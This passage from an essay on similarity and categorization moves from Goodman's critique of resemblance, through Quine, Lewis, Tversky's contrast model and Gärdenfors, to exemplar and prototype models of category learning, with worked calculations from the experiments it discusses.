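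Goodman does consider qualities that people can arrange in order, but he replies that they can arrange them in more than one. By frequency, middle C is more like the D next to it than the C an octave above (about 262 hertz, against 294 for the D and 523 for the higher C), but musicians give both C's the same name. I think the right conclusion for the second half of the dilemma is that resemblance is informative once someone has chosen a dimension and an ordering, but doesn't determine that choice.

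Biologists found something similar in practice. In the 1960s and 1970s, numerical taxonomists used computers to classify organisms by overall similarity, hoping to avoid theoretical assumptions. According to *Similarity*, the method produced too many classifications, because different choices of principal components (combined dimensions that the program extracts from the data) gave different groups. Researchers also had to decide how similar the members of a group must be. Bacteriologists tended to require 70% similarity, while other biologists chose 90%, 95% or 99%.

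### Quine's innate spacing of qualities

Those who reply to Goodman generally say that some respects of similarity matter more than others. The philosopher W. V. Quine attributed the difference to human and animal psychology. In his essay *Natural Kinds*, Quine (1969) says that people expect the next emerald to be green because two green emeralds are more similar than two grue emeralds of which only one is green. He admits that this notion of similarity has doubtful scientific standing, but thinks nobody could learn without it.

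Quine's argument is about conditioning. An animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond to a pink ellipse more readily than to a blue triangle. Without what Quine calls a "prior spacing of qualities", all stimuli would be equally alike, as in the ugly duckling theorem, and the animal could never form a habit. So some ranking of respects must be in place before learning starts, and in that sense it is innate.

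This explains agreement very well. Two children who see the same emeralds will both take "green" to mean green, if their senses and brains space the colours in the same way. It doesn't follow that either child is right about a new case. Quine supposes that our sense of similarity fits the regularities of nature well enough for primitive predictions to succeed because natural selection shaped it. But a creature that expected emeralds to be grue would have found just as many of them before 2050 and left just as many descendants. Perhaps such a creature's brain would need a calendar, and evolution would favour a simpler brain. That plausibly explains why no such creature exists, but it concerns the complexity of brains and isn't evidence about the colour of emeralds.

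Quine also doesn't treat the innate standard as final. People's sense of similarity changes as they grow up, and science eventually replaces it with "a similarity determined by scientific hypotheses". Zoologists can correct a community that classes whales as fish, because their theory of descent and anatomy predicts more about whales. So when Quine's account gives a correct verdict on a novel case, the verdict's authority comes from the scientific theory, which can overrule the innate standard. There is no such theory for comparing bags at an airport.

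### Lewis's natural properties

David Lewis, another American philosopher, thought the world itself determines which properties make things similar. He agreed with Goodman that properties in general can't explain similarity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural/Non-Natural Distinction* explains that for Lewis any set of actual and possible objects has a corresponding property, however miscellaneous the set. But his 1983 paper, *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, distinguished a small minority of perfectly natural properties from the rest. Things resemble one another by sharing natural properties. On this view, membership in the class {1,2,4} doesn't contribute to resemblance, and "green" is a better guide to emeralds than "grue" even if nobody has ever thought so.

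This would give Goodman's opponents a standard that a whole community could get wrong, which Quine couldn't provide. But it is hard to say which properties are natural without excluding those that make ordinary objects resemble each other. Lewis took his examples from physics, such as the charge and mass of particles. Blumson, following the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer, objects that everyday objects don't typically resemble one another in these respects. Two red suitcases, for example, are alike in colour, which is not a property of this kind.

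Blumson also shows that shortening the list of properties alone often fails to restore differences in resemblance. Dropping all predicates that apply to nothing removes 2^4 = 16 of the 256 predicates, because four of the eight complete descriptions fit none of the bags in the example. But any two bags still share 64, because a predicate that two bags satisfy applies to something. If one keeps only the eight complete descriptions, every pair of bags has a resemblance of zero, because each bag satisfies one description and no two bags satisfy the same one.

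The Australian philosopher David Armstrong proposed something in between. He accepted properties formed with "and", provided that something has them, and rejected properties formed with "or" or "not". If a thing is red and round, and both are properties, then "red and round" is a property too. But "red" is logically equivalent to "red, or red and round", which joins two properties with "or", so Armstrong's rule excludes it unless "red" and "red and round" are the same property. The same argument applies to "round". So "red" and "round" would have to be the same property, and each thing would have only one property.

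Blumson's own solution is to keep all the properties and weight them by how natural or important they are. He requires that joining incompatible predicates with "or" never produces one with more weight than its parts, and generally costs some weight. In his notation, each predicate a has a peculiarity p(a) between 0 and 1, its weight is 1 − p(a), and

p(a or b) ≥ p(a) + p(b)

whenever a and b can't both be true of the same thing. It follows that "red or going to Lisbon" can never weigh more than "red". "Red or orange" can weigh more than "yellow or purple", as it intuitively should.

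These rules remove the obstacle that made all pairs equally similar, but they don't determine the weights. Blumson deliberately leaves open whether the weights reflect objective naturalness, as Lewis thought, or importance to someone, as Goodman did. The inequality doesn't settle whether "red" should weigh more than "8 kg", and it doesn't rule out "grue". "Grue" is the disjunction of "green and examined early" and "blue and examined late", but "green" is likewise the disjunction of "green and examined early" and "green and examined late". To rank "green" higher, one has to add that it is more natural.

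Even a complete list of natural properties would settle only some novel cases. It might well settle them for Rey's example of water, but it would be a poor guide to collecting luggage. Weight is presumably a more natural property than ownership, but a passenger who picks out a suitcase by its weight may take someone else's.

### Relative to a context

The remaining reply is that similarity varies with context but is not therefore empty. The expression "to the left of" is useful even though it, too, means nothing until one says to the left of what. Goodman grants that similarity is definite enough in the circumstances of ordinary speech. In later formal models by the psychologist Amos Tversky and the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, the context determines the features and their weights, and one can then calculate how similar two things are.

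This answers the charge of emptiness. It also answers the counting argument, because no real context makes all 256 predicates relevant. Goodman is right that importance is volatile and depends on people's interests, but that is a problem only for someone who wants a single ranking for all occasions.

When a context includes a purpose, it can also make a judgment of similarity correct, not just widely shared. The pilot wants to balance the load, so she makes a mistake if she swaps an 8 kg bag for a 23 kg one because both are red, even if everyone at the airport would have done the same. Two people with different purposes can choose different bags as most like bag 1 and both be right, and there may be no further question about which bag is *really* most like it.

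Judging which bags are most alike requires knowing the context, which examples alone may not reveal. Suppose a trainee at the airport sees bag 1 on the belt and hears someone say over the loudspeaker, "Bring another one like that." However closely she inspects the four bags, she has no reason to choose any one of the other three until she knows whether the pilot or a passenger is speaking and what they want the bag for.

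## North Korea, China and how a comparison selects the features that count

The trainee at the airport can't choose a bag until she knows who is speaking. But when psychologists ask people how similar two countries are, without saying in what respect, people answer readily and agree fairly well. They must get the respects from somewhere, and they may find many of them while making the comparison.

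### Similarity in two directions

Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, asked 69 Israeli students which of two sentences they would rather use. Sixty-six chose "North Korea is similar to Red China", and three chose "Red China is similar to North Korea". He then had two groups of 77 students rate the similarity of 21 pairs of countries from 1 to 20, with the countries in each pair reversed for the second group. According to Tversky and Gati's *Studies of Similarity*, the students rated North Korea's similarity to China at about 14.2 on average and China's similarity to North Korea at 13.13.

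Distances on a map can't differ in this way. Any measure of distance has to satisfy three axioms:

- *Minimality*: the distance from a thing to itself is 0, and no distance is less than 0.
- *Symmetry*: the distance from a to b equals the distance from b to a.
- *Triangle inequality*: going from a to c by way of b is never shorter than going directly.

If dissimilarity were a distance, the two ratings would be equal, so they break the axiom of symmetry.

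The effect is small, however. Across the 21 pairs, ratings averaged only 0.42 points higher when the more prominent country came second, and for some pairs, such as Japan and the Philippines, ratings were higher when it came first. The effect is also hard to reproduce. In *Asymmetries of comparison*, Aguilar and Medin (1999) had 84 students rate pairs of countries and animals on a nine-point scale. When the countries appeared together in one block, their ratings averaged 5.48 in one direction and 5.39 in the other, and the difference was not reliable. Aguilar and Medin found asymmetric ratings only when the direction varied among the questions each person answered.

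Tversky got a clearer result from a task that involved no ratings. He and a colleague flashed two block letters at 32 people and asked whether the letters were identical. The participants knew one of the letters, the standard, in advance. They wrongly answered "same" 17.1% of the time when the other letter was part of the standard, as F is part of E, and 12.4% of the time when the standard was part of the other letter.

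His case against the other two axioms is weaker. He argues against minimality by pointing out that people are better at recognizing some identical pairs as identical than others, and that in some experiments they identify an object as a different one more often than as itself. He argues against the triangle inequality with an example adapted from William James. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because it is nearby, and Cuba was similar to Russia in its politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. This example is not experimental evidence, and ratings can't easily test the axiom because a rating scale has no natural zero, so a constant can be added to every distance. Distances of 1, 1 and 3 violate the axiom, but adding 2 to each gives 3, 3 and 5, which satisfy it.

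### The contrast model

Tversky proposed describing each thing by a set of features instead of a position on a map. If A is the set of features of a, and B is the set of features of b, his *contrast model* gives the similarity of a to b as

s(a,b) = θf(A∩B) − αf(A\B) − βf(B\A).

Here A∩B contains the features that a and b share, A\B those that only a has, and B\A those that only b has. In the simplest version, f adds up the weights of the features in a set. The numbers θ, α and β depend on the task.

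Suppose a student thinks of four features that North Korea and China share, two that only North Korea has and six that only China has. Each feature has a weight of 1, and θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2.

| Comparison | Shared | Only the first country | Only the second country | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea to China | 1 × 4 | 0.8 × 2 | 0.2 × 6 | 4 − 1.6 − 1.2 = 1.2 |
| China to North Korea | 1 × 4 | 0.8 × 6 | 0.2 × 2 | 4 − 4.8 − 0.4 = −1.2 |

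Scores can be negative, since only their order matters. Tversky makes α larger than β because he thinks people focus on the subject of the comparison. The students knew more about China, so it had more features of its own, and these counted heavily when China came first. If someone asks how similar the two countries are to each other, neither is the subject, and α and β should be equal. With both at 0.5, the score is 0 in either direction.

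The wording of a question can also change how much shared features count. Tversky asked 30 students which pair of countries was more similar, West and East Germany or Ceylon and Nepal, and 67% chose the Germanys. He asked another 30 which pair was more *different*, and 70% chose the Germanys again. This fits the model if people give shared features more weight when they judge similarity than when they judge difference. The students knew a lot about the two Germanys, so they could think of many shared features for the first question and many differences for the second.

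Goodman showed that counting every shared property gives the same total for every pair of things. People asked to describe something list only a small selection of its properties, and counting those is a better guide to similarity. Tversky had 40 students list features of 12 vehicles, and the totals ranged from 21 for a sled to 71 for an airplane. The numbers of shared and unshared features together had a correlation of 0.72 with other students' similarity ratings. Weighting each feature by how many students mentioned it, and giving shared features less weight the more vehicles had them, raised the correlation to 0.87.

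This is a good prediction, but Tversky acknowledges that the calculation starts after people have extracted a limited list of relevant features from everything they know about a thing. The contrast model describes how people combine those features, and a critic like Goodman will want to know how people chose them.

### Austria's closest match

Tversky's partial answer was that the weights depend on what else is under consideration. He asked two groups of 35 students which of three countries was most similar to Austria. Both groups could choose Sweden or Hungary, but the third option was Poland for one group and Norway for the other.

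| Third option | Chose Sweden | Chose Hungary | Chose the third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 49% | 36% | 15% |
| Norway | 14% | 60% | 26% |

According to Tversky, people tend to sort the things they compare into groups, and the features that separate the groups count for more. When other students had to divide the four countries into two pairs, 60% put Austria with Sweden if the list included Poland, and 96% put Austria with Hungary if Norway replaced Poland. Poland and Hungary both had communist governments, so politics was a natural way to divide the first list. On the second list, Norway and Sweden were an obvious geographical pair.

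A simpler explanation is that Norway took votes from Sweden. Someone who thinks Austria is like a Scandinavian country can choose only Sweden from the first list, but either Sweden or Norway from the second. Sweden's share fell by 35 percentage points, and Norway received 26%. If all of Norway's supporters would otherwise have chosen Sweden, a change in weights is needed to explain only the remaining 9 points, or about three students in a group of 35.

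Evers and Lakens (2014), in *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*, repeated Tversky's experiments with larger samples and a plan registered in advance. They also asked people to rank all three options, which shows whether people place Sweden above Hungary regardless of how many put Norway first. They found an average effect of 4.75 percentage points in people's choices. After removing the effect of split votes, they found no evidence of a remaining effect in the combined data. They also describe an earlier experiment with geometric shapes that did find a small remaining effect, with 55% of rankings in the predicted direction, compared with 50% expected by chance. Vote-splitting therefore probably explains most of the large effect in the Austrian example.

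Tversky and Gati found a related effect that vote-splitting can't explain, because it appeared in ratings. They had students rate the similarity of pairs of neighbouring countries, such as Brazil and Uruguay or Italy and Switzerland. Some lists contained only American pairs, some only European pairs, and some both. The same pairs scored an average of 0.57 points higher out of 20 in the mixed lists. Being European distinguishes countries only when the list also includes non-European ones, and two countries that share the feature then seem more alike. Five of the 16 pairs scored lower in the mixed lists, though, including Sweden and Norway, which fell from 17.09 to 15.03.

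### Finding respects by comparing

In *Respects for Similarity* (1993), Medin, Goldstone and Gentner replied to Goodman. They accepted that things are similar only in particular respects, but argued that people determine many of these respects while making the comparison. They ran three experiments to test this.

In the first experiment, 24 students saw 21 pairs of drawings and typed what the drawings in each pair had in common and how they differed. Seventeen pairs included an ambiguous drawing. One had three clear prongs and a stub that could pass for a fourth. Some students saw it beside a figure with three prongs, and others saw it beside a figure with four. On average, 15.75 descriptions of an ambiguous drawing agreed with the figure beside it, and 4.86 agreed with the figure that the student hadn't seen. The differences that students listed showed the same tendency. Those who saw the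 figure with four prongs often wrote that the ambiguous drawing had a warped prong on the right, so they were counting the stub as a prong.

The second experiment used 17 pairs of words, such as "cows" and "dogs". Thirty-six students answered questions of the form "How similar is X to Y?" and listed what X had in common with Y. Half of them saw each pair in the opposite order. They listed 2,103 features, and two judges decided whether each was more typical of X, more typical of Y or neutral. Most were neutral. The judges agreed that 368 were more typical of Y and 312 were more typical of X. For example, students were more likely to mention that both animals live on farms when they compared dogs to cows than when they compared cows to dogs.

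The difference is modest, and the instructions may have contributed to it by telling students to consider Y before listing anything, though the researchers report similar results from a follow-up without this instruction. The result also suggests another explanation for the asymmetry between North Korea and China. Tversky thought people concentrate on the first country's distinctive features, whereas Medin and colleagues think people take well-known features of the second country and check whether the first has them too. Being communist may have come to mind more readily for China, in which case students would have noticed this shared feature more when China came second. The experiment's ratings don't support either explanation very well, since students rated China's similarity to Korea 12.21 and Korea's similarity to China 11.35.

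In the third experiment, 63 students rated how similar words were on a nine-point scale, seeing the words either in separate pairs or three at a time. Black and white scored 2.2 as a separate pair and 4.0 when red was also shown, while black and red rose only from 4.2 to 4.9. According to the researchers, people who see only black and white notice that they are opposites, whereas red draws attention to their shared lack of hue. Students rated sunrise as more similar to sunbeam than to sunset in separate pairs (5.2 against 4.6), but as more similar to sunset when all three words appeared together (6.4 against 5.7).

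Medin and colleagues also describe an experiment that bears more directly on how people extend a concept. One group of people judged Dobermans to be more like raccoons than sharks. A second group had to say whether a Doberman was more likely to belong with a boar, a lion and a shark or with a boar, a lion and a raccoon, and they chose the set with the shark, probably because Dobermans, boars, lions and sharks are all ferocious. Comparing the Doberman with one animal at a time would have given the opposite answer, because ferocity stands out only when people consider the animals in the set together.

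### Matching roles

The account so far describes a thing as a list of features, which leaves out how its parts are related. Medin and colleagues discuss a study by Arthur Markman and Dedre Gentner in which one picture shows a woman receiving something and another shows a woman giving something to a squirrel. The two women look alike, but the woman in the first picture has the same role as the squirrel in the second, since both are receiving something.

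The experimenter pointed to the woman in the first picture and asked what in the second picture went with her. People chose the squirrel far more often if they had first rated how similar the two pictures were. Looking at the pictures for longer didn't have the same effect.

*Structural alignment* pairs the parts of two things so that relations as well as attributes match. An attribute, such as being a woman, belongs to one thing, while a relation, such as giving, connects two or more. Computer models of alignment first collect all the local matches, even those that conflict, such as woman with woman and woman with squirrel. They then build sets of matches in which each part is paired only once and paired parts stand in corresponding relations. The best set is generally the one with the largest connected system of matches. Pairing giver with giver, receiver with receiver and gift with gift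 preserves the whole event, so it can be a better match than pairing the two women.

Alignment also affects which differences people notice. When asked how motels differ from hotels, people mention that guests usually stay one night in a motel and several in a hotel. This difference depends on a similarity, that people sleep in both. When asked how motels differ from hammers, they say things like "you can't stay in a hammer". Counting features can't distinguish these two kinds of difference, because which differences are comparable depends on how people match the parts of the two things.

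### Several maps with adjustable scales

The Swedish philosopher Peter Gärdenfors kept the idea of similarity as distance, but gave up the single fixed map. In his book *Conceptual Spaces* (2000), he describes things by their positions in several spaces of qualities, called domains. Colour, shape and taste are domains, and colour has the dimensions of hue, saturation and brightness. The context determines how much weight each domain and dimension gets. Increasing a dimension's weight stretches its axis, just as measuring the shells in millimetres instead of centimetres stretched the differences in length.

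An account of this kind can handle the example of Jamaica, Cuba and Russia. Suppose geography and politics are separate domains, with these invented distances:

| Pair | Geography | Politics |
|---|---|---|
| Jamaica and Cuba | 1 | 9 |
| Cuba and Russia | 9 | 1 |
| Jamaica and Russia | 10 | 10 |

Each column satisfies the triangle inequality, since 1 + 9 = 10. The inequality fails only if the first distance comes from geography and the second from politics, because 1 + 1 is less than 10. So the example may show that people change domains halfway through, rather than that they have no distances in mind.

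As with the shells, changing the weights can change how a new case is classified. If the total distance is a weighted sum of the two columns, and Jamaica and Russia are the paradigm cases of two categories, Cuba falls in Jamaica's category when geography has more weight and in Russia's when politics does.

The same explanation could account for asymmetric ratings, if naming China second changes the weights. But if a theorist can choose new weights after seeing each result, the account will fit almost any result. It makes a prediction only if the theorist sets the weights beforehand, using something other than the similarity judgments, such as a separate sorting task.

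Gärdenfors restricts natural properties to regions of a single domain in which anything lying between two members is also a member. Green passes this test, and "grue" fails because it combines colour with time. This reasonably explains why people don't learn "grue" from a few emeralds, but it assumes a space with hue as one of its dimensions. A community that grew up with "grue" and "bleen" could presumably propose a different space.

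### Predictable respects and correct ones

These theories and experiments weaken Goodman's dilemma that a claim of similarity is either empty or idle. People can often tell from the context and the two things themselves in which respects they are being compared, so they can learn from a comparison before anyone has stated what the things have in common.

Medin and colleagues imagine someone hearing that quaggas are similar to zebras. They guess, without having tested it, that the listener would be fairly confident that quaggas have hooves but less sure about stripes, because having hooves is connected with many other facts about zebras. This would be a sensible way to reason. The quagga, an extinct South African zebra, had hooves, and its stripes were mainly on the front half of its body.

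The choice of respects is therefore more regular than Goodman's examples suggest, though nobody has described all the rules it follows. Medin and colleagues call their account a framework rather than a full model, and say that existing computer models lack a good way to construct new features. They also concede that if people's goals and beliefs determine what seems similar, then the explanation lies in those goals and beliefs rather than in similarity. Practice with labelled examples can also change feature weights by teaching people which differences to ignore.

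Even if such laws were complete, they would predict people's judgments without showing that the judgments were correct. A psychologist might forecast exactly how many students will match Austria with Sweden, but couldn't tell from the forecast whether the students who chose Hungary were wrong. As with the bags, that depends on what the match was for. Sweden would have been the better answer for someone guessing how Austria was governed in 1977, and Hungary for someone guessing which country bordered it.

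People don't always place an object in the category it seems most similar to. Medin and colleagues describe an experiment by the psychologist Lance Rips, who asked people to imagine an object three inches across. They thought it was more similar to a quarter than to a pizza, but more likely to be a pizza. Presumably they knew that pizzas come in many sizes, whereas the mint makes every quarter just under an inch wide.

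## Geometric figures and the learning of feature weights

People who say that a three-inch object is more likely to be a pizza than a quarter must have learned that size matters more for coins than for pizzas. Psychologists can follow this kind of learning from the beginning by inventing categories of geometric figures. They choose the features and decide which figures belong together, so they know exactly what evidence a learner has had when a new figure appears.

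### Nine cards

Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, designed an experiment for which the prototype and exemplar accounts predict different results. They showed 32 volunteers nine cards, five in category A and four in category B. The figures on the cards varied in colour, form, size and number, with two possible values for each. The experimenters changed the roles of the colours, forms and so on from person to person, so the table shows the cards as one volunteer might have seen them. The last column gives the average number of errors on each card during training.

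| Category | Card | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| A | one large red triangle | 4.9 |
| A | one large red circle | 3.3 |
| A | two large red circles | 3.2 |
| A | two small red triangles | 4.8 |
| A | two large green triangles | 4.5 |
| B | one small red triangle | 5.5 |
| B | one large green triangle | 5.2 |
| B | two small green circles | 3.9 |
| B | one small green circle | 3.1 |

The volunteers saw one card at a time, guessed A or B, and heard whether they were right. Training ended when a volunteer got through all nine cards without a mistake, or after 16 runs. Of the 32 volunteers, 19 managed an errorless run. The task is hard because no single feature separates the A cards from the B cards. Most A cards are red, for example, but one is green, and one B card is red.

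The two accounts make different predictions about the first two cards. The most common values in category A are red, triangle, large and two, so its prototype is a card with two large red triangles, which nobody saw during training. The single large red triangle differs from this prototype only in number, while the single large red circle differs in both number and form. If people compare cards with a prototype, the triangle should be easier to learn. Changing the feature weights can't reverse this prediction, because the circle has the same difference in number as the triangle, as well as the difference in form.

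If people compare cards with other cards they remember, the circle should be easier than the triangle. Two other A cards differ from the circle in just one feature, and no B card does. The triangle differs in just one feature from only one A card (the circle) and from two B cards (the small red triangle and the large green one), so a learner reminded of a similar card will often give the wrong answer. The volunteers did make more errors on the triangle (4.9) than on the circle (3.3).

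Medin and Schaffer explained this with a rule for combining features. Each feature has a number between 0 and 1, which is how similar two cards remain if they differ in that feature. The similarity of two cards is the product of the numbers for the features in which they differ. Suppose each number is 0.16, close to the values that fitted the data best. The triangle's similarities to the A cards, including itself, total 1 + 0.16 + 3 × 0.16², or 1.24, and its similarities to the B cards total 0.32. The predicted chance of the answer A is the first total divided by the sum of both, or 79%. The same calculation for the circle gives 94%. In a test after training, the volunteers put the triangle in A 78% of the time and the circle 88% of the time.

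Multiplication allows a single difference to outweigh any number of likenesses. Medin and Schaffer's example is a mannequin, which looks like a human being in many ways but nobody counts as one. If the difference between living and lifeless things has a value near 0, the total similarity is near 0 whatever the other features are. This might also help with Prien's objection that a walk resembles games in many ways, though someone would still have to say which feature of a walk has the value near 0.

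The evidence from the two cards is fairly narrow. The difference between them in the test after training was not statistically reliable. The two kinds of model ranked the cards in that test about equally well, with rank correlations of 0.81 for the exemplar model and 0.79 for the rival class of models, which includes prototypes. The exemplar model predicted errors during training better (0.99 against 0.81). When Medin and Schaffer repeated the experiment with drawings of faces, the difference in errors was reliable only among the 14 volunteers who mastered the task, but all 14 were later faster to classify the face further from the prototype.

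The volunteers put the prototype, which they had never seen, in category A 94% of the time. The exemplar model predicts almost the same figure, 93%, because four of the five A cards differ from the prototype in only one feature and no B card is that close. It does so without any stored prototype, although psychologists had taken results like this as evidence that people store prototypes.

Shown another new card, with two small green triangles, half the volunteers said A and half said B. Seventeen gave the highest confidence rating, 6 of them for A and 11 for B. In another of their experiments, Medin and Schaffer gave no feedback on new cards because "there were no right or wrong answers". They had assigned categories only to the training cards and had no rule for the others.

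### The Generalized Context Model

In 1986 the psychologist Robert Nosofsky extended Medin and Schaffer's rule to features that vary by degree, such as length. His *Generalized Context Model* has become the standard exemplar model, and linguists have applied it to the history of words. *Reconciling categorization and memory via environmental statistics* (Devraj, Griffiths and Zhang, 2024) sets out a common version in three steps.

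The first step is to measure the distance between the new item i and each remembered item x:

d(i,x) = w₁|i₁ − x₁| + w₂|i₂ − x₂| + … + wₘ|iₘ − xₘ|

Here i₁ is the new item's value on the first feature, and w₁ is that feature's weight. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, so a learner can give one feature more weight only by giving others less. The formula is a city-block distance, which suits features like size and colour that people can easily attend to separately. For features that people tend to perceive as a whole, such as the brightness and saturation of a colour, psychologists usually prefer a weighted straight-line distance.

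The second step turns distance into similarity:

s(i,x) = e^(−c·d(i,x))

The number c is the *sensitivity*. The larger it is, the faster similarity falls with distance.

The last step is a choice rule. If S_A is the sum of the new item's similarities to all the remembered members of A, and S_B is the same for B, then

P(A) = S_A / (S_A + S_B).

Some versions also multiply each total by a bias, since a person may prefer one answer whatever the item is.

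Medin and Schaffer's multiplication rule is a special case of similarity that declines exponentially with distance. If two cards differ in two features, their distance is w₁ + w₂, and their similarity, e^(−c(w₁ + w₂)), equals e^(−cw₁) × e^(−cw₂). A similarity value of 0.16 for each of four features weighted 0.25 corresponds to a sensitivity, c, of about 7.3.

### Shepard's argument for the exponential

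Shepard (1987) gave grounds for using the exponential in the second step. According to *Toward a Universal Law of Generalization for Psychological Science*, the probability that a response learned to one stimulus carries over to another falls roughly exponentially with the distance between them in a "psychological space". Shepard also argued that a sensible animal should generalize this way.

Suppose a bird eats a berry and falls ill. Some range of berry sizes presumably has the same effect, but the bird doesn't know how wide the range is or where in it the first berry lies. If the range is L millimetres wide and the first berry could equally well be anywhere in it, the chance that the range also contains a berry d millimetres larger is 1 − d/L, or zero if d is greater than L. If the width is equally likely to be 2, 4 or 8 mm, averaging the three chances gives 0.71 for a berry 1 mm larger,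 0.42 for 2 mm, 0.17 for 4 mm and 0 for 8 mm. The chance drops quickly at first and then more slowly, because only the wide ranges include much larger berries.

With some assumptions about L, the result is exactly exponential. If the probability density of L is μ²L·e^(−μL), the average chance is

∫ μ²L·e^(−μL) · (1 − d/L) dL = e^(−μd),

where L runs from d to infinity. Shepard showed that other reasonable assumptions lead to similar curves.

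This derivation does not fully cover Nosofsky's model, which adds up similarities to many stimuli. *Generalization, similarity, and Bayesian inference* points out that the derivation applies only to generalization from one stimulus to another. But the exponential pattern also appears in other tasks. In *Unsupervised categorization as similarity-based generalization*, Alvarez found that when people made up their own names for unfamiliar objects, the probability of giving two objects the same name fell exponentially with their dissimilarity.

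Shepard's law doesn't answer Goodman's question about respects. Psychologists construct the space from people's responses, by looking for distances that make generalization the same decreasing function everywhere. It is a real discovery that a single simple curve then fits so many kinds of stimuli, but we can't use the law to decide whether the bird should compare berries by size or by colour.

### How labels change the weights

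In 1961, Shepard and two colleagues published an experiment that suggests learners work out for themselves which features to ignore. People learned to sort eight figures, one for each combination of two shapes, two colours and two sizes, into two categories of four. In one version, category A might contain the black triangles and the white squares, so size was irrelevant. In another, category A contained one figure, such as a small black triangle, and the three figures that differed from it in a single feature. People learned the first version faster.

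With equal weights, Nosofsky's model predicts the wrong order of difficulty. At a sensitivity of 3, it predicts an average accuracy of 61% in the first version and 69% in the second. If learners in the first version give size no weight and divide the weight equally between shape and colour, their predicted accuracy rises to 70%. In the second version all three features matter, and ignoring one lowers predicted accuracy to 66%. So the model can explain the order of difficulty if learners shift weight towards the features that separate the categories.

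Nosofsky tested this idea more directly in 1986, and again in a follow-up, *Further tests of an exemplar-similarity approach to relating identification and categorization*. In the follow-up, people first had to identify each of 16 stimuli individually. Nosofsky used their mistakes to draw a map that placed stimuli close together if people often confused them. He then used the map to predict how people would sort the stimuli in four categorization tasks. The predictions were accurate, but their accuracy depended on letting the feature weights change systematically from one task to the next.

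This is good evidence that people don't have a single fixed standard of similarity even for simple figures. It is weaker evidence about how the weights change, because the researcher estimates the weights from the sorting itself. Nosofsky added the constraint that people distribute their attention in a way that nearly maximizes correct answers. The researcher can then calculate the best weights from the categories, before looking at how anyone sorted the figures, as in the example with shape and colour.

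### Two features that always coincide

Labels can't guide the weights in this way when two features always go together. Suppose someone learns category A from a red circle and category B from a green triangle, and then sees a red triangle. If red and circle count as 0, and green and triangle as 1, the three figures are (0,0), (1,1) and (0,1). The red triangle differs from the A case only in form and from the B case only in colour. The table gives the model's predictions with city-block distance and a sensitivity of 3.

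| Weight on colour | Weight on form | Distance to A | Distance to B | Chance of calling the red triangle A | Chance of a correct answer on each training case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.95 |

In the first row, the similarities are e^(−0.6) = 0.549 and e^(−2.4) = 0.091, which gives 0.549/(0.549 + 0.091) = 0.86. The last column is the same in every row because the two training cases differ in both features, so the distance between them is always the sum of the two weights, which is 1 whether they are 0.8 and 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5, or 0.2 and 0.8. Three learners with these weights would therefore perform identically throughout training but disagree about the red triangle.

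More training of the same kind wouldn't help. If every red thing in the training set is a circle and every green thing is a triangle, any two training cases differ in both colour and form or in neither. The distance between them then depends on the sum of the two weights, not on how the learner divides it. The learner can infer from the labels that colour and form together matter more than size, but not which of the two matters. Gradient descent would adjust both weights by the same amount at every step, so the difference between them would never change. How a learner classifies the red triangle therefore depends on something other than the labels, such as a habit of naming things by their shape or a very bright red.

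If a teacher adds one more label, saying that the red triangle is an A, a learner with a weight of 0.8 on colour now has a 94% chance of classifying it correctly, compared with 67% for a learner with a weight of 0.8 on form. The labels therefore favour colour. Given the remaining combination, a green circle, the first learner has an 80% chance of answering B, and the second has an 87% chance of answering A. If the teacher had called the red triangle a B instead, the labels would have favoured form. The training cases allow either label, so a learner who guessed wrongly beforehand had not overlooked anything in them.

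### Prototypes early, exemplars later

At least 30 studies later used Medin and Schaffer's arrangement of nine cards, and most of the laboratory evidence favoured exemplars. The psychologists J. David Smith and John Paul Minda objected that such experiments use small categories with little to distinguish them. People who have only four or five members of each category to learn, and can't find a clear pattern, may well memorize each member.

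In 1998 Smith and Minda fitted both kinds of model to people's answers at successive stages of learning. The prototype model did much better early on, but the exemplar model did better by the end. Devraj and colleagues describe one of these tasks, which had 14 nonsense words in two categories. The first category contained its prototype, "gafuzi", five words that differed from it by one letter, and an exception that differed from it in five of its six letters but was one letter away from the other category's prototype. Someone who went by prototypes would get most of the words right and the exceptions wrong, and could correct those mistakes by memorizing the exceptions. One would therefore expect a shift from prototypes to exemplars in a task like this.

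Nosofsky and Safa Zaki replied in 2002 that the comparison had put the exemplar model at a disadvantage. If a learner's similarity totals favour A by 3 to 1, the choice rule implies that they answer A 75% of the time, but a real person might answer A almost every time. Nosofsky and Zaki allowed for this by raising each total to a power, γ. With γ = 4, the ratio becomes 81 to 1 and the chance of A rises to 99%. The prototype model doesn't need γ because it has only one similarity for each category, and raising e^(−cd) to the power γ is the same as multiplying c by γ. Nosofsky and Zaki argued that an exemplar model with γ could explain Smith and Minda's results, and that it predicted people's classifications of new items better than prototype models did.

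The algebra supports their complaint about the comparison. It also shows that a small change to the choice rule can reverse the ranking of the two accounts, so it is hard to infer what people have stored from how well a formula fits their answers.

Devraj and colleagues raised a different doubt, about memory. People generally forget particular items faster than they forget the gist, so it is odd that they should rely more on particular items as time goes on. They suspected the schedule of the experiments. Smith and Minda's participants saw every word equally often throughout, whereas in ordinary life something that has not come up for a long time is unlikely to come up again soon. (Earlier researchers had found this pattern in newspaper headlines, electronic mail and what parents say to children.)

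So Devraj and colleagues gave 60 people the usual schedule and another 60 a more realistic one. Both groups answered 616 questions about the same 14 words. On the realistic schedule, a new word appeared every 35 questions, came up often at first and then became steadily rarer. The exemplar model's advantage over the prototype model grew with time on the usual schedule, as before, but shrank on the realistic one. The conclusion also held when the models included γ. A second set of experiments, which varied the number of exceptions, gave similar results.

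This makes it unlikely that people always use prototypes or always use exemplars. They seem to rely on one or the other depending on how often old cases return and how many exceptions a category has. A single learning system could use both. *Cobweb (2024)* reports that one computer model, which builds a hierarchy of categories as it processes new items, can learn in a prototype-like or an exemplar-like way.

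The dispute between prototype and exemplar theories also matters less for some new cases than the literature might suggest. In the red triangle example, each category had only one known member, so the prototype and the exemplar were the same. The chance of answering A still ranged from 0.14 to 0.86, depending only on the feature weights.

### Ten thousand photographs

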